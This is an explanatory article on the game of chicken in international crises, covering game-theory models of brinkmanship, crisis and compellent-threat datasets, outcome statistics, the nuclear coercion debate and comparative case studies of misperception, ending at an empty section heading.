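# Historical and experimental evidence on how rivals play chicken

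## The game of chicken and what counts as giving way

Chicken is a game for two players in which each does best by standing firm while the other yields, and both do worst if neither yields. The name comes from a contest in which two drivers race towards each other down the middle of a road. The first to swerve is the "chicken", and if neither swerves the cars collide. Biologists call the same game hawk–dove and use it to model two animals competing for food or territory. Chicken became a common analogy for nuclear confrontation after the philosopher Bertrand Russell compared Cold War diplomacy to it in 1959.

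### The payoff table

The table below shows the payoffs in the game, with side A's first in each cell and side B's second. Any numbers ranked in the same order would also make a game of chicken.

| | B yields | B stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| **A yields** | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| **A stands firm** | +1, −1 | −10, −10 |

In a political contest, a side yields when it drops a demand or accepts its opponent's to avoid a clash. It stands firm when it holds to a demand or position while the risk of a clash grows.

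A's best choice depends on what A expects B to do. If B will yield, A gets 1 by standing firm and 0 by yielding. If B will stand firm, A gets −10 by standing firm and −1 by yielding. The game therefore has two outcomes in which exactly one side yields and neither side could do better by changing only its own choice. Game theorists call such an outcome a Nash equilibrium. Mutual yielding is not an equilibrium, because either side could do better by standing firm. Since A and B have the same payoffs, the payoffs can't be used to predict which side will yield, but they give each side a reason to appear unable to yield.

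A third equilibrium exists, in which both sides leave the choice partly to chance. Suppose B stands firm with probability *p*. If A yields, A's expected payoff is −*p*. If A stands firm, it is (1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × (−10), or 1 − 11*p*. A will leave the matter to chance only if the two are equal, and that happens at *p* = 0.1. The general formula is

*p* = (T − R) / ((T − R) + (S − P))

where T is the payoff from standing firm alone, R the payoff when both yield, S the payoff from yielding alone and P the payoff from the crash. With the numbers in the table, both sides yield 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), exactly one yields 18% of the time, and they crash 1% of the time. If the crash is worth −100 instead of −10, the probability of standing firm drops to 0.01 and the chance of a crash to one in ten thousand.

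A 1% chance of disaster is hard to see in a short record, since fifty such games in a row would pass without a crash about 60% of the time. In equilibrium, each side's probability of standing firm depends on its *opponent's* payoffs. If the crash becomes ten times worse for A alone, B stands firm less often and A behaves exactly as before. Few people would expect real leaders to act this way. The formula is more useful as a benchmark for the choices people make in laboratory experiments than as a forecast.

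### Risk that builds over time

Governments in a crisis move in turn and watch each other's replies, rather than choosing once and simultaneously. If A moves first and cannot take the move back, B gets −1 if it yields and −10 if it doesn't, so it should yield. The economist Thomas Schelling described this in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of a 1966 book on military threats, using a term from accident law, which holds responsible whichever party had the "last clear chance" to avoid a collision. Schelling argued that in strategy, the side that leaves this last chance to its opponent often has the advantage. For example, an army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, so the enemy has to decide whether to advance against troops who can only fight.

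A government that threatens to start a nuclear war with another nuclear power is also threatening its own destruction, so its opponent has good reason to doubt that it would go through with it. In 1960, Schelling first proposed a solution, which was to make a threat that leaves something to chance. History News Network's *Nuclear Deterrence and Things Left to Chance* quotes a passage describing this as "the deliberate creation of a recognizable risk of war" which nobody fully controls. He compared the situation to two climbers roped together near the edge of a cliff. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, but on loose stones in a gusty wind, either can frighten the other by stepping closer to the edge.

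This is brinkmanship, which means deliberately raising a shared risk of disaster so that the other side yields first. The word predates the theory. According to Arms Control Wonk (2017), the American politician Adlai Stevenson coined it in response to an interview in which Secretary of State John Foster Dulles spoke of going "to the brink".

The political scientist Robert Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, formalized the idea in a simple model. In his model, a crisis is more likely to run out of control the longer it lasts, and each state decides how long to hold on. Resolve generally means how much loss or risk a side will bear before it yields. Powell defined it as the largest risk of a nuclear strike that a state would accept to prevail. If the payoffs are *w* for winning, −*s* for submitting and −*d* for disaster, a state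 will accept a risk *r* as long as *w*(1 − *r*) − *dr* is at least −*s*. The largest such risk is (*w* + *s*)/(*w* + *d*). With the payoffs in the table above, this is 2/11, or about 18%. If the payoff for a crash is −100 instead, it is about 2%.

States usually run much less risk than their resolve, which is the most risk they would accept. Powell compared a crisis to an auction in which the bids are amounts of risk. The higher bidder wins, but both sides run only the amount of risk in the lower bid, since the danger stops growing when the first side quits. In one numerical example, each state thinks there is an even chance that the other's resolve is 10% or less. A state whose own resolve is 10% then quits at a risk of about 1.5%, because holding on longer adds danger without making victory certain. Powell therefore objected to scholars who took leaders' visible reluctance to run risks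 as evidence against brinkmanship, since a leader can be reluctant to take each further risk and still prefer it to backing down.

*We haven't got but one more day* (Dixit, McAdams and Skeath, 2023) presents a similar model of the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, with one step for each of its thirteen days. At each step a side can concede or defy. If both defy, catastrophe follows with a probability that rises each day and reaches certainty at the last step, where the game becomes the one-shot table again. Neither side knows how much the other fears catastrophe. Those who fear it most concede early, so each further day of defiance suggests that the opponent is tougher than it first seemed. A side that would rather suffer the catastrophe than lose never concedes.

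In these models, if both states know which of them is more resolute, the less resolute one gives way before any risk arises. Crises happen when the balance of resolve is unclear, so the recorded cases are not a random sample of disputes, a problem known as a selection effect. The outcome of a crisis also does not show which state was more determined. *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information* (Powell 1988), which uses an earlier and more elaborate model, found that the more resolute state may lose and that correcting misperceptions (wrong beliefs about an opponent) can make a crisis less stable. These results are all theoretical. Powell noted that Schelling never systematically tested whether events could slip out of control in the way his argument requires, though later research on accidents and the command of nuclear forces filled much of that gap.

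### Deterrence, compellence and the fait accompli

How hard a threat is to obey depends partly on what it demands. A deterrent threat is meant to stop an opponent from changing the existing situation, and a compellent threat to make the opponent change it. Schelling, who introduced the word "compellence", explained the difference with two cars. A driver who parks across the road can wait, and the other driver has to decide whether to collide. A driver who wants a parked car out of the way has to drive so fast that only the parked driver can prevent the crash.

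Compellence therefore needs things that deterrence can often do without. It needs a deadline, because otherwise the target can put off complying forever, and the deadline must leave enough time to comply. The demand must make clear how far the target has to go, whereas "stop where you are" needs no explanation. The target also needs some assurance that one concession will not lead to another demand. Blockades are attractive in crises partly because they blur the distinction between compellence and deterrence. The ships take up position and wait, and the opponent must choose whether to run into them.

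Compliance is also easier to see when a threat demands action than when it demands restraint. A state that never attacks can say it never meant to, but one that pulls out its troops a week after an ultimatum can hardly say it was leaving anyway. Schelling recalled that Dulles used to say the United States had no vital interest in Quemoy, a small island held by the Chinese Nationalists, but could not leave under duress. More Chinese pressure only hardened the American refusal.

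Humiliation of this kind changes the game by making it worse to yield alone. If the payoff from doing so falls from −1 to −5 for both sides, the equilibrium chance of standing firm rises from 10% to 17%, and the chance of a crash from 1% to nearly 3%. Resolve on Powell's measure rises from 18% to 55%. Saving face, which means yielding in a way that hides or softens the appearance of defeat, has the opposite effect. Schelling thought vague or private demands could be useful here because they are less embarrassing to meet, though harder to understand. A leader who drops a public threat may also suffer politically at home, which political scientists call an audience cost.

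Instead of making demands, a challenger can present the opponent with a fait accompli, a change imposed before the opponent can respond. The opponent must then accept the change or escalate. In the table's terms, the challenger has already stood firm and hopes that the opponent prefers −1 to −10. Schelling used the term salami tactics for a more cautious version, a series of intrusions each too small to be worth a fight. An opponent that resists takes on the difficult task of compelling the challenger to undo the change. The United States was in that position in 1962, after the Soviet Union had put missiles in Cuba despite American warnings.

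Some scholars think this is how most crises work. Dan Altman's *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* (2015) argues that a challenger looks for gains it can simply take and its adversary sets red lines to prevent this, whereas the usual view treats crises as contests in signalling resolve. Altman later gathered data on 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024. According to the Dickey Center's summary of the resulting book (*Dan Altman*, 2026), seizing a small area and then trying to avoid war has become the main form of conquest, and miscalculated seizures started many of the wars since 1945. On that evidence, the players in a territorial crisis often do not approach each other from equal distances, as the two drivers do, because one has already seized territory when the other has to decide.

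### Deciding who gave way

Experimenters choose the payoffs in a game of chicken, but historians have to infer them. Calling a crisis "chicken" assumes that each government would rather have yielded than fought, and that may be wrong. If a leader in the table's position valued a humiliating retreat at −12 and war at −10, standing firm would be the better choice whatever the opponent did. If war followed, observers might conclude that somebody had misjudged a game of chicken, even though that leader's payoffs didn't fit the game. Dixit and colleagues had to choose the payoffs in their Cuban model themselves, and they picked numbers consistent with participants' estimates of the danger.

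It is also uncertain who the players are. Dixit and colleagues describe each side in 1962 as a coalition of people with different aims and information, and say that neither leader fully controlled his subordinates. Schelling similarly argued that coercion may change individuals' minds without moving their government if those individuals lack the authority to act.

Who yielded depends in turn on what each side wanted, and crises rarely end in one of the table's four cells. In a compromise, both sides give up part of what they demanded. In a stalemate, the confrontation ends or fades with neither side's demand met. Even a clear win can be disputed. When the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles from Cuba, most observers thought the United States had won, but General Curtis LeMay, the head of the US Air Force, wanted to attack anyway and declared, "We lost!" The Soviets had obtained an American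 promise not to invade Cuba and a secret one to remove US missiles from Turkey. Whether they yielded with compensation or made a trade depends on why they had put missiles in Cuba. Successful deterrence is even harder to count, because there is no event to record and the deterred side has good reason to deny that it was ever tempted.

Each kind of evidence overcomes part of this problem. Crisis datasets record triggers, violence and outcomes across many confrontations, so they can give base rates (how often an outcome occurs in a class of cases), but researchers have to code each side's goals from the outside. Comparative studies and histories of single standoffs use letters, minutes and memoirs to recover what leaders believed at the time, but they cover few cases and the archives are uneven. In laboratory games, the payoffs are known and every choice is recorded, but players who crash lose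 only a little money. Survey experiments vary one feature of an imagined crisis, such as whether a president made a public threat, and measure how respondents judge a leader who backs down. Simulations, with people or language models playing the leaders, let researchers follow a whole sequence of moves and rerun the same crisis, but without the fear a real one would bring.

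## How often crises end in war, surrender or compromise, and who yields

Most of the statistics on how crises end come from three collections of historical cases. Their compilers were asking different questions, and the share of cases that end in war depends heavily on what they counted.

### What counts as a case

The International Crisis Behavior (ICB) project, which the political scientists Michael Brecher and Jonathan Wilkenfeld started in 1975, studies how governments behave under pressure from abroad, so it defines a crisis by what leaders believe. Under the definition Brecher and Wilkenfeld (2003) give in *International Crisis Behavior Project, 1918–2001*, a state is in crisis when its most senior decision-makers perceive a threat to basic values, a limited time to respond and a high probability of military hostilities. For each state in crisis, coders record the trigger, the state's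 response, the level of violence and the outcome. The latest version of the data contains 512 crises between 1918 and 2021, with 1,131 entries for individual states.

The Correlates of War Project's *Militarized Interstate Disputes (v5.0)* covers cases between 1816 and 2014 in which one state threatened, displayed or used force against another, whether or not either government felt that a crisis was under way. *The Dyadic Militarized Interstate Disputes (MIDs) Dataset Version 3.0* (Maoz, Johnson and colleagues, 2019) describes how coders combine incidents, such as a mobilization or a clash between border patrols, into disputes. Two incidents belong to the same dispute if they share participants, a location and at least one issue, and occur no more than six months apart.

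The original dispute data contained many mistakes. The corrected version, *Gibler-Miller-Little (GML) MID Data*, changes more than 72% of the original data, and its compilers recommend dropping 373 disputes, almost 15% of the total. For 19 of these, they could find no source that supported the original coding. Two of the compilers, Douglas Gibler and Steven Miller, later built a replacement, described in *The Militarized Interstate Confrontation Dataset, 1816-2014* (2024). The new dataset gives a range of deaths for every case, which makes it easier to follow confrontations from threat to war.

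None of these datasets separates compellent threats from deterrent ones, so Todd Sechser of the University of Virginia assembled a third collection. *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) identifies 210 episodes in which one state explicitly demanded that another make a material change to the existing situation and threatened force if it refused. Sechser left out threats against rebel groups, threats between states already at war, and demands to accept a fait accompli, because the target of such a demand can comply by doing nothing. He also excluded a warning that Zhou Enlai, the Chinese premier, gave in 1950 to keep American troops from advancing into North Korea, because they had not yet crossed the border and so had nothing to reverse.

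Schelling thought that a compellent threat needs a deadline, but Sechser also counted threats without one, and he reports that few compellent threats set an explicit deadline. Leaders usually prefer to keep their options open.

| Dataset | Years | Cases | What qualifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Crisis Behavior | 1918–2021 | 512 crises | Leaders perceive a threat to basic values, limited time and likely hostilities |
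| Militarized Interstate Confrontations | 1816–2014 | 1,881 confrontations | A state threatens, displays or uses force against another |
| Militarized Compellent Threats | 1918–2001 | 210 episodes | A state demands a material change and threatens force |

The collections overlap little. Even when Sechser matched cases generously, only 27% of ICB crises and 7% of militarized disputes from the same years corresponded to a compellent threat in his dataset.

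### How violent crises become

Most pairs of countries have no quarrel, so the rate of war across all pairs is close to zero and is little help in estimating the risk of war once troops are moving. Rao (2026), in *Revenge of the Experts*, recommends starting from the record of past crises instead. In the ICB data since 1945, about three quarters of crises involved violence, but only 17% became full-scale wars. About a third involved minor clashes, a quarter serious clashes, and the remaining quarter no violence.

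Crises that began with a violent act escalated to serious clashes or full-scale war about 61% of the time, compared with about 19% for those that began with a non-violent military move, such as a mobilization or a show of force, and about 23% for those that began with a verbal, political or economic act. Part of this gap arises because a crisis that opens with an invasion is already close to a serious clash and can reach one without any later failure of nerve or judgment. The lower figures are therefore a better starting point for estimating the risk of escalation when both sides are still manoeuvring.

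Crises were also more likely to escalate when leaders saw a threat to their country's existence. About 69% of those crises escalated to serious clashes or war, compared with about 37% of crises in which leaders saw less at stake. However, coders usually judge leaders' beliefs in hindsight, and a crisis that ended in war may look graver than one that ended in talks. Even at face value, the figures mean that about three in ten crises that leaders saw as existential stopped short of serious fighting.

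War is much rarer in the confrontation data, which include many smaller incidents. *Summary Statistics of the Militarized Interstate Confrontation (MIC) Data Set* (Gibler and Miller, 2023) lists 102 confrontations that reached war, or 5% of the total. Nobody died in 1,303 confrontations, or 69%. An analyst who knows only that a border skirmish has occurred should therefore start from a much lower chance of war than one who knows that leaders expect hostilities and think time is short.

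The participants went no further than a verbal threat in only 62 of the 1,881 confrontations, while force short of war was the highest level reached in 1,126. This fits poorly with the usual picture of crisis bargaining, in which threats come first and force comes later. Jones, Bremer and Singer, who described an earlier version of the dispute data in 1996, likewise found that many disputes begin with the use of force. That fits Altman's view that many crises begin with a fait accompli.

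### How confrontations end

Surrender and compromise are harder to identify than war. Coders of the dispute data distinguish between a victory by one side and a yield by the other, which is close to the distinction between winning a fight and winning a game of chicken. They also code compromise and stalemate separately. Researchers often merge these categories because some are rare. Maoz and colleagues, for example, counted a yield by one side as a victory for the other, and combined compromise with stalemate as a draw. This is reasonable for studying who came out ahead, but it no longer distinguishes a state that gave in to avoid a war from one that lost on the battlefield.

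Stalemates have become much more common over time, according to Jones and colleagues, and settlements, whether negotiated or imposed, have become less common. They also found that longer disputes were more likely to end in a settlement. A recorded stalemate can be a minor incident rather than a tense standoff in which neither side backed down. In February 1994, for example, Hungary put its border guards on alert because it feared Yugoslav reprisals if Western forces bombed targets in the region. Yugoslavia did nothing, and the coders recorded a stalemate. If newspapers and governments now report more incidents of this kind than they did in the nineteenth century, part of the trend may come from better records.

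In *Summary Statistics of the Militarized Interstate Confrontation Endings (MICend) Data Set*, Gibler and Miller (2023) examined 568 confrontations that ended after their last military incident. Of these, 208 (37%) ended in a written treaty and 204 (36%) ended with no agreement. In another 73 (13%), one side decided on its own to withdraw. The rest ended in other ways, such as an exchange of letters, a joint communiqué or a government announcement. In twelve cases, the participants joined a larger war.

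Unilateral withdrawal looks most like a swerve, though a government may also withdraw because it has achieved its aim. Treaties are even harder to interpret, since one may record a fair bargain or one side's capitulation. About 12% of the 568 endings involved a change of policy, 11% a transfer of territory and 4% a change of regime. These figures, from Gibler and Miller, give some idea of what states concede, but not of whether they conceded more than they received. The 568 cases are also fewer than a third of all confrontations. The others ended with their last incident, so the share of all confrontations that ended without an agreement is probably well above 36%.

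Even skilled coders can disagree about who won a dispute. Maoz and colleagues researched each pair of opponents in multi-state disputes by hand and compared their results with two datasets that computer programs had extracted from the standard files. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship, the outcomes in their data correlated at 0.31 with one extracted version and at 0.08 with the other. In the 1991 Gulf War, for example, a program that counts every member of the winning coalition as a winner will include Kuwait, which Iraq occupied throughout the war. It will also count Jordan as a loser, although Jordan took no military action against the coalition. Such coding choices can change conclusions about which kinds of states tend to win. In the hand-coded data, a greater gap in power made a win for the initiator more likely relative to a draw. In both extracted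 versions, that relationship was too weak to distinguish from chance.

### The opening moves

The first act in a crisis is a strong clue, and the reply to it may matter too. In *Escalation Management in the Early Stages of International Crisis*, Beardsley, Wilkenfeld and colleagues (2024) studied this in 300 crises between 1963 and 2019, using an extension of the ICB data. They coded the challenger's trigger, the defender's response and the challenger's counter-response each as violent or non-violent. "Defender" here means the state that finds itself in a crisis, which may be the one that wants to change the existing situation.

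Restraint can reassure an opponent that it is safe to step back, but it can also look like weakness. A state that uses force can demonstrate its resolve, at the risk of provoking the other side or making it politically harder for them to retreat. Beardsley and colleagues therefore expected restraint to work best for states whose strength nobody doubts. They estimated the response and the counter-response together in a statistical model, allowing for unobserved factors that might influence both.

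Five of the eighteen predictions held up. Defenders were more likely to answer a non-violent trigger without violence if the challenger had high military spending or many allies. They were also more likely to do so if they had an ally with many other commitments, perhaps because such an ally has good reason to avoid being dragged into a war. Challengers were more likely to meet restraint with restraint if they had an ally of this kind or a good human rights record. The predictions about democracy and political stability failed.

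The results on stakes need more caution. Beardsley and colleagues expected restraint to work especially well for a state with a lot to lose, but found the opposite. They then noticed that states were more likely to answer violence with violence when the stakes were low, and suggested that governments hit back more freely when they expect the fighting to stay limited. In 36 crises, including an exchange of fire on the India–Pakistan border in 2014, the participants perceived little threat and yet all three opening moves were violent. Their explanation is plausible and need not conflict with the higher escalation rate in existential crises, since patrols can trade fire without the clash becoming serious. But the researchers thought of it after seeing the results, and they call the finding speculative. The finding nevertheless became one of three "deterrence principles" in a paper written for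 a project supporting US Strategic Command.

A crisis that starts calmly can also end in war. The study lists the Iraq crisis of 2002 among the cases in which one side's restraint was met with restraint from the other, because Iraq answered American demands by admitting weapons inspectors. The United States responded by invading in March 2003.

### Who gives way to a threat

Sechser's data come closest to showing who yields, since every case contains a demand that the target could accept or refuse. Targets complied in full with 87 of the 210 threats, or 41.4%. This figure counts partial compliance as failure, so some of the failures were compromises. Compliance also required the target to make the change itself. Iraq refused to leave Kuwait in 1990 and a coalition drove it out, so Sechser codes the case as a failed threat followed by successful force. He also does not credit the American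 threat against Iran with the release of the American hostages in 1981, because the threat had faded by then.

Some targets complied fully only after the challenger had used force. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann applied a stricter rule in *Standoffs*, a chapter of their 2017 book on nuclear coercion, counting a threat as successful only if the target met all the demands and the challenger used no force. By that rule, about 30% of threats succeeded.

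By comparison, Sechser cites two earlier studies in which deterrent threats made to protect another state worked 59% and 50% of the time. The gap fits Schelling's view that compellence is harder than deterrence, though some of the "deterred" states may never have planned to attack.

The table gives full-compliance rates for several kinds of challenger.

| Feature of the threat | Success rate with it | Success rate without it |
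|---|---|---|
| Challenger made a show of force | 50.0% (81 of 162) | 12.5% (6 of 48) |
| Challenger had nuclear weapons and target did not | 18.2% (6 of 33) | 45.8% (81 of 177) |
| Challenger spent more on its military | 36.2% (59 of 163) | 59.6% (28 of 47) |
| Challenger was a democracy | 40.0% (26 of 65) | 42.1% (61 of 145) |

Threats that came with a show of force were four times as likely to succeed as threats without one. Theories of costly signalling predict this, because a bluffing government will be less willing to pay for a mobilization. But governments may also mobilize mainly when they care a great deal about the dispute, and targets may be responding to that resolve. Sechser's comparison can't separate these explanations. It does suggest that targets seldom give in at once to a verbal threat. When they do, the challenger has no need to mobilize, so these cases should raise the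 success rate of threats without a show of force. Yet only six of those 48 threats succeeded.

In these data, threats by elected leaders worked no better than anyone else's. This is evidence against the popular theory that elected leaders' threats are more believable because they face higher audience costs if they back down. Earlier tests of the theory relied mostly on the ICB and dispute data, in which many cases contain no threat.

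### Why stronger challengers seem to do worse

Challengers with bigger military budgets fail more often, which is surprising, and even more surprisingly, a nuclear monopoly is a handicap. Sechser suggests one possible reason is that a powerful challenger can easily make further demands, so its target has more reason to resist the first.

A different explanation is that strength helps, but selection effects hide this in the data. Suppose a strong state and a weak state each want 200 concessions from their neighbours, half easy to give and half hard. The neighbours grant the strong state 90 of the easy ones without a threat. It threatens over the other ten and gets six, and it threatens over all 100 hard ones and gets 30. The weak state gets nothing without threats. It threatens over the 100 easy ones and gets 50, but makes no threats over the hard ones because nobody would believe them. The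 strong state wins 126 concessions to the weak state's 50, yet only 33% of its threats succeed, compared with 50% of the weak state's.

| | Granted without a threat | Threats made | Threats that succeeded | Success rate of threats | Total concessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong state | 90 | 110 | 36 | 33% | 126 of 200 |
| Weak state | 0 | 100 | 50 | 50% | 50 of 200 |

The strong state gets more than twice as many concessions, and its threats over easy issues succeed more often than the weak state's. A researcher who collects only threats would still find that the weak state succeeds more often, because the strong state gets its easiest wins without making a threat.

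The political scientist James Fearon showed that this can happen in deterrence too. An alliance is a visible sign that the defender cares about its ally. Cautious challengers stay away, so those who challenge anyway are the most determined. Among recorded crises, alliances can therefore be associated with *failed* deterrence, even if they prevent many attacks.

Selection can also make strength look more useful than it is, if strong states make threats only when they expect to win. The raw comparison therefore can't show how useful strength is without evidence on disputes that never became crises. The ICB project's website now has a dataset of "near crises", which may help fill this gap.

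### The dispute over nuclear weapons

These problems are central to a long argument about whether nuclear weapons help a state get its way. Kyle Beardsley and Victor Asal used the ICB data in a 2009 article and concluded that nuclear weapons help states prevail even when they do not "use" them. In 2013 Matthew Kroenig, also relying on ICB outcomes, argued that a larger arsenal is an advantage against another nuclear power. By the logic of brinkmanship, a state that would suffer less in a nuclear war can accept a greater risk of one.

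Sechser and Fuhrmann reply that the ICB data are poorly suited to this question. They cite a 2012 analysis by Sechser and Alexander Downes, which found that about 85% of the crisis observations in the ICB data contain no coercive threat. In the dispute data, barely 10% of cases contain one. The victories coded in these data often did not result from an opponent giving in. In 1964, for example, Belgian paratroopers in American aircraft rescued hostages from rebels in the Congo, and the Soviet Union denounced the operation. The ICB data list this as a victory for the United States and a defeat for the Soviet Union, so studies such as Kroenig's treat it as a win by one nuclear power over another. But the United States had not threatened the Soviet Union, which had conceded nothing. Many such studies also count the Gulf War as an American victory because the coalition won the war after Iraq had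 rejected its ultimatum.

Using Sechser's threat data and their stricter definition of success, they found that nuclear-armed challengers succeeded 20% of the time and others 32%. When only the challenger had nuclear weapons, the rate was 16%, against 33% in all other cases. After they adjusted for the balance of conventional power, past conflict between the two states, what was at stake and whether the challenger made a show of force, the estimated success rate was still lower for nuclear challengers, at 29% against 41%, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. They also found no nuclear advantage when they counted warheads instead of just noting who had them, or when they counted threats as successful if the target suffered fewer than 100 deaths.

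Kroenig and colleagues also argued in 2015 that nuclear weapons embolden states to take greater risks in crises. Sechser and Fuhrmann found little sign of this. Nuclear challengers made a show of force in about 78% of cases and non-nuclear challengers in about 74%, and the difference was no larger after adjusting for the same factors as Kroenig's study. However, a show of force is a crude measure of risk-taking because the category includes both ordinary troop exercises and nuclear alerts.

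The obvious objection is that nuclear powers may get what they want without threats, or may save their threats for the hardest cases, like the strong state in the example. Sechser and Fuhrmann made three checks:

- They compared the issues. About 51% of nuclear challengers' demands concerned territory or leadership, which states usually value most, against 72% of other challengers' demands.
- They looked for a nuclear advantage separately in high-stakes and low-stakes crises, and found no consistent one in either.
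- They modelled the decision to make a threat together with its success. Nuclear states were no more likely to make threats, and their threats were no more likely to succeed.

The checks make it less plausible that selection is hiding a large advantage, but they don't rule it out. The type of issue is a rough guide to how much a target cares, since one policy demand may be trivial and another may threaten a government's survival. A model of who makes threats also depends on measuring the right causes. The sample is smaller than it looks because several states sometimes made a threat together, and the ten successes by nuclear challengers came from only seven crises.

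Most of the cases are also a poor test of whether raising the risk of nuclear war works. Of the 41 failures by nuclear challengers, six were South African threats in the 1980s against neighbours that supported the African National Congress. Nobody needed to fear a nuclear strike over that support, so we learn little from these failures about what happens when a state does raise that risk. According to Sechser and Fuhrmann, significant nuclear brinkmanship occurred in only two of the crises with failed threats, the Sino-Soviet clash of 1969 and the India–Pakistan crisis of 2001–02. Challengers implied nuclear attack in two of the crises with successful threats, over Suez and Cuba. Sechser and Fuhrmann regard the rarity of brinkmanship as evidence for their theory, because it suggests that leaders avoid nuclear risks even when avoiding them means political defeat. It also leaves very few cases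 for judging whether taking such risks works.

The two camps partly measure different things. A nuclear state could win more ICB crises by fighting well, or because opponents avoid challenging it, and still have no better record with explicit demands. Sechser and Fuhrmann's evidence is more relevant to who yields, and it does not support the idea that nuclear weapons make ordinary compellent threats more effective. It is much less informative about deterrence or a contest between two nuclear powers. Research on these questions continues. *A Century of International Crisis Behavior* (Wilkenfeld, Beardsley and James, 2026) includes a chapter by Kyungwon Suh on nuclear weapons and deterrence in crises, and another on near crises between states with nuclear weapons in the background.

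### Why no dataset isolates chicken

A base rate for chicken would have to come from cases in which both sides preferred yielding to a clash and both knew that a clash was possible. None of the datasets selects for such cases. The ICB definition of a crisis covers what leaders expect and fear, but not how they rank the possible outcomes, and it doesn't require both sides to see a crisis. *One-Sided Crises in the International System* (Hewitt and Wilkenfeld 1999) identified 109 cases between 1918 and 1994 in which one state saw a crisis and its main adversary did not. These make up about a quarter of the crises in the data for those years, and they don't count as chicken because only one side recognized the danger.

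Sechser's compellent threats are closer to chicken, but some of the challengers may have been bluffing, and others may have wanted a refusal as an excuse for war. He kept these cases on purpose, since the target could not have known at the time which threats were sincere. He also left out faits accomplis, which excludes many other confrontations. His data count the American demand that the Soviets remove their missiles from Cuba as a compellent threat, but not the Soviet decision to put them there.

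Contests between two nuclear powers are the closest match to the game's disastrous final cell, and they are very rare. Sechser and Fuhrmann's lists of threats by nuclear-armed challengers contain only seven against a target that also had nuclear weapons:

| Year | Challenger and target | Demand | Success under their strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | Soviet Union, Britain | Withdraw from the Suez Canal area | Yes |
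| 1962 | United States, Soviet Union | Withdraw missiles from Cuba | Yes |
| 1969 | Soviet Union, China | Withdraw from Zhenbao Island | No |
| 1969 | Soviet Union, China | Negotiate over disputed territory | No |
| 1970 | United States, Soviet Union | Stop building a submarine base in Cuba | Yes |
| 1979 | Soviet Union, China | Withdraw from Vietnam | No |
| 2001 | India, Pakistan | Suppress terrorist organizations | No |

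Three of the seven threats succeeded, but seven cases are too few to support a percentage. A looser rule would count four successes, because China agreed to talks in 1969 after minor fighting. Nuclear weapons may not have made the difference in every case, and Britain in 1956 was also under pressures other than the Soviet threat. None of the seven threats led to a nuclear war, but they belong to only six separate crises. Even if each crisis had a one-in-ten chance of nuclear war, the chance of all six passing without one would be more than half.

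## Comparative studies of how leaders misread their opponents

Datasets that show a threat failed rarely show why the challenger expected it to work. Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing looked for the reasons across many crises in *Conflict Among Nations* (1977), as did Lebow in *Between Peace and War* (1984, first published in 1981). The two books have shaped much of the later debate.

### Working out which game each side was playing

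Snyder and Diesing's study covered sixteen crises. Professors and graduate students at the University at Buffalo, where the two worked, wrote histories of individual crises, some as long as books. They covered thirteen in depth and did less on the Bosnian crisis of 1908, the US–Japanese crisis of 1940–41 and the American alert during the 1973 Yom Kippur War. Zagare (2018) has made these histories available to other scholars in *The Deterrence Project*.

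Snyder and Diesing used the historical record to infer how each government ranked four outcomes: winning, compromising, yielding and a breakdown that could mean war. A government that would rather yield than fight has the preferences of a chicken player. If its opponent would rather fight than yield, but would prefer a compromise to either, they named the game "called bluff". If the opponent prefers a fight even to a compromise, the game is "bully". In both games, the side less afraid of a fight should win, provided that each knows the other's ranking. Chicken was only one of several games in their study, and a leader could go badly wrong by assuming that the opponent was also a chicken player.

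They also found that some bargainers treated their first impression of the opponent as a guess and revised it as the crisis went on. Others, both hard-liners and soft-liners, had such fixed views that they took almost any message as confirmation. In this account, it is normal to misread an opponent at first, and the outcome depends more on whether anyone corrects the mistake.

The payoff tables are the weaker part of Snyder and Diesing's work. O'Neill (1990), in *A Survey of Game Theory Models on Peace and War*, finds many of their accounts easier to follow as a series of moves than as two-by-two tables. Zagare and Slantchev, in *Game Theory and Other Modeling Approaches*, describe a similar mismatch across the early literature. O'Neill adds that a model of a past event can't be credited with predicting it, since the modeller already knows the outcome. A modeller can easily infer that a state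 preferred to yield because it yielded, and then use that preference to explain why it yielded.

Asking people directly avoids this circularity, but few researchers have managed it. In the 1980s, the psychologist Scott Plous sent questionnaires to the US Senate, the Israeli and Australian parliaments and the Soviet Politburo, asking how much each superpower would gain or lose if either cut its nuclear arsenal. Thirty-two senators sent back data, according to O'Neill, and the Politburo did not respond.

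### Why leaders start crises they go on to lose

Richard Ned Lebow used 27 historical cases and sorted crises by how they began:

- In a justification of hostility, a government has already decided on war and makes demands that it expects its target to refuse. Austria-Hungary's ultimatum to Serbia in July 1914 is an example.
- A spinoff crisis is a by-product of another conflict, like the one between Germany and the United States when German submarines fighting Britain killed Americans at sea.
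- In a brinkmanship crisis, a government challenges an opponent's commitment because it expects the opponent to back away rather than fight.

Of the three types of crisis, only brinkmanship crises resemble chicken. A government that wants a pretext for war has not misjudged its opponent when the opponent refuses its demands, so grouping the three types together would exaggerate how often leaders misread their opponents.

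Lebow found that in most of the brinkmanship crises, the initiator had no good evidence that its opponent lacked the strength or the will to resist. Usually, the defenders had defined their commitments clearly, repeated them in public, had the means to defend them and gave every sign that they would. Most of the initiators had to back down or go to war.

In Lebow's explanation, the leaders in these cases believed that they faced a domestic or foreign danger that only a successful challenge could remove. Because backing down would leave that danger in place, they convinced themselves that the other side would back down. Psychologists call this a motivated error, because the belief comes from a need rather than from the evidence. Once committed, the leaders also ignored warnings that the policy might fail.

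Egypt's leaders misjudged Israel in the War of Attrition in 1969, a case Janice Gross Stein studied in later work with Lebow. They felt they could not accept Israel's occupation of the Sinai but lacked the forces to retake it, so they chose a limited war that would inflict many casualties on Israel. They assumed that Israel, wanting to keep its casualties down, would not escalate. Israel responded with bombing raids deep inside Egypt. Egypt's leaders had expected Israel to fight but misjudged how far it would go, and their plan depended on that misjudgment.

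Egypt attacked again in 1973 because its leaders thought that doing nothing would be worse than fighting. This time they had not misjudged Israel's resolve. A firmer or clearer Israeli threat would probably have made little difference, because a government that prefers war to the existing situation isn't playing chicken.

### How a message goes wrong

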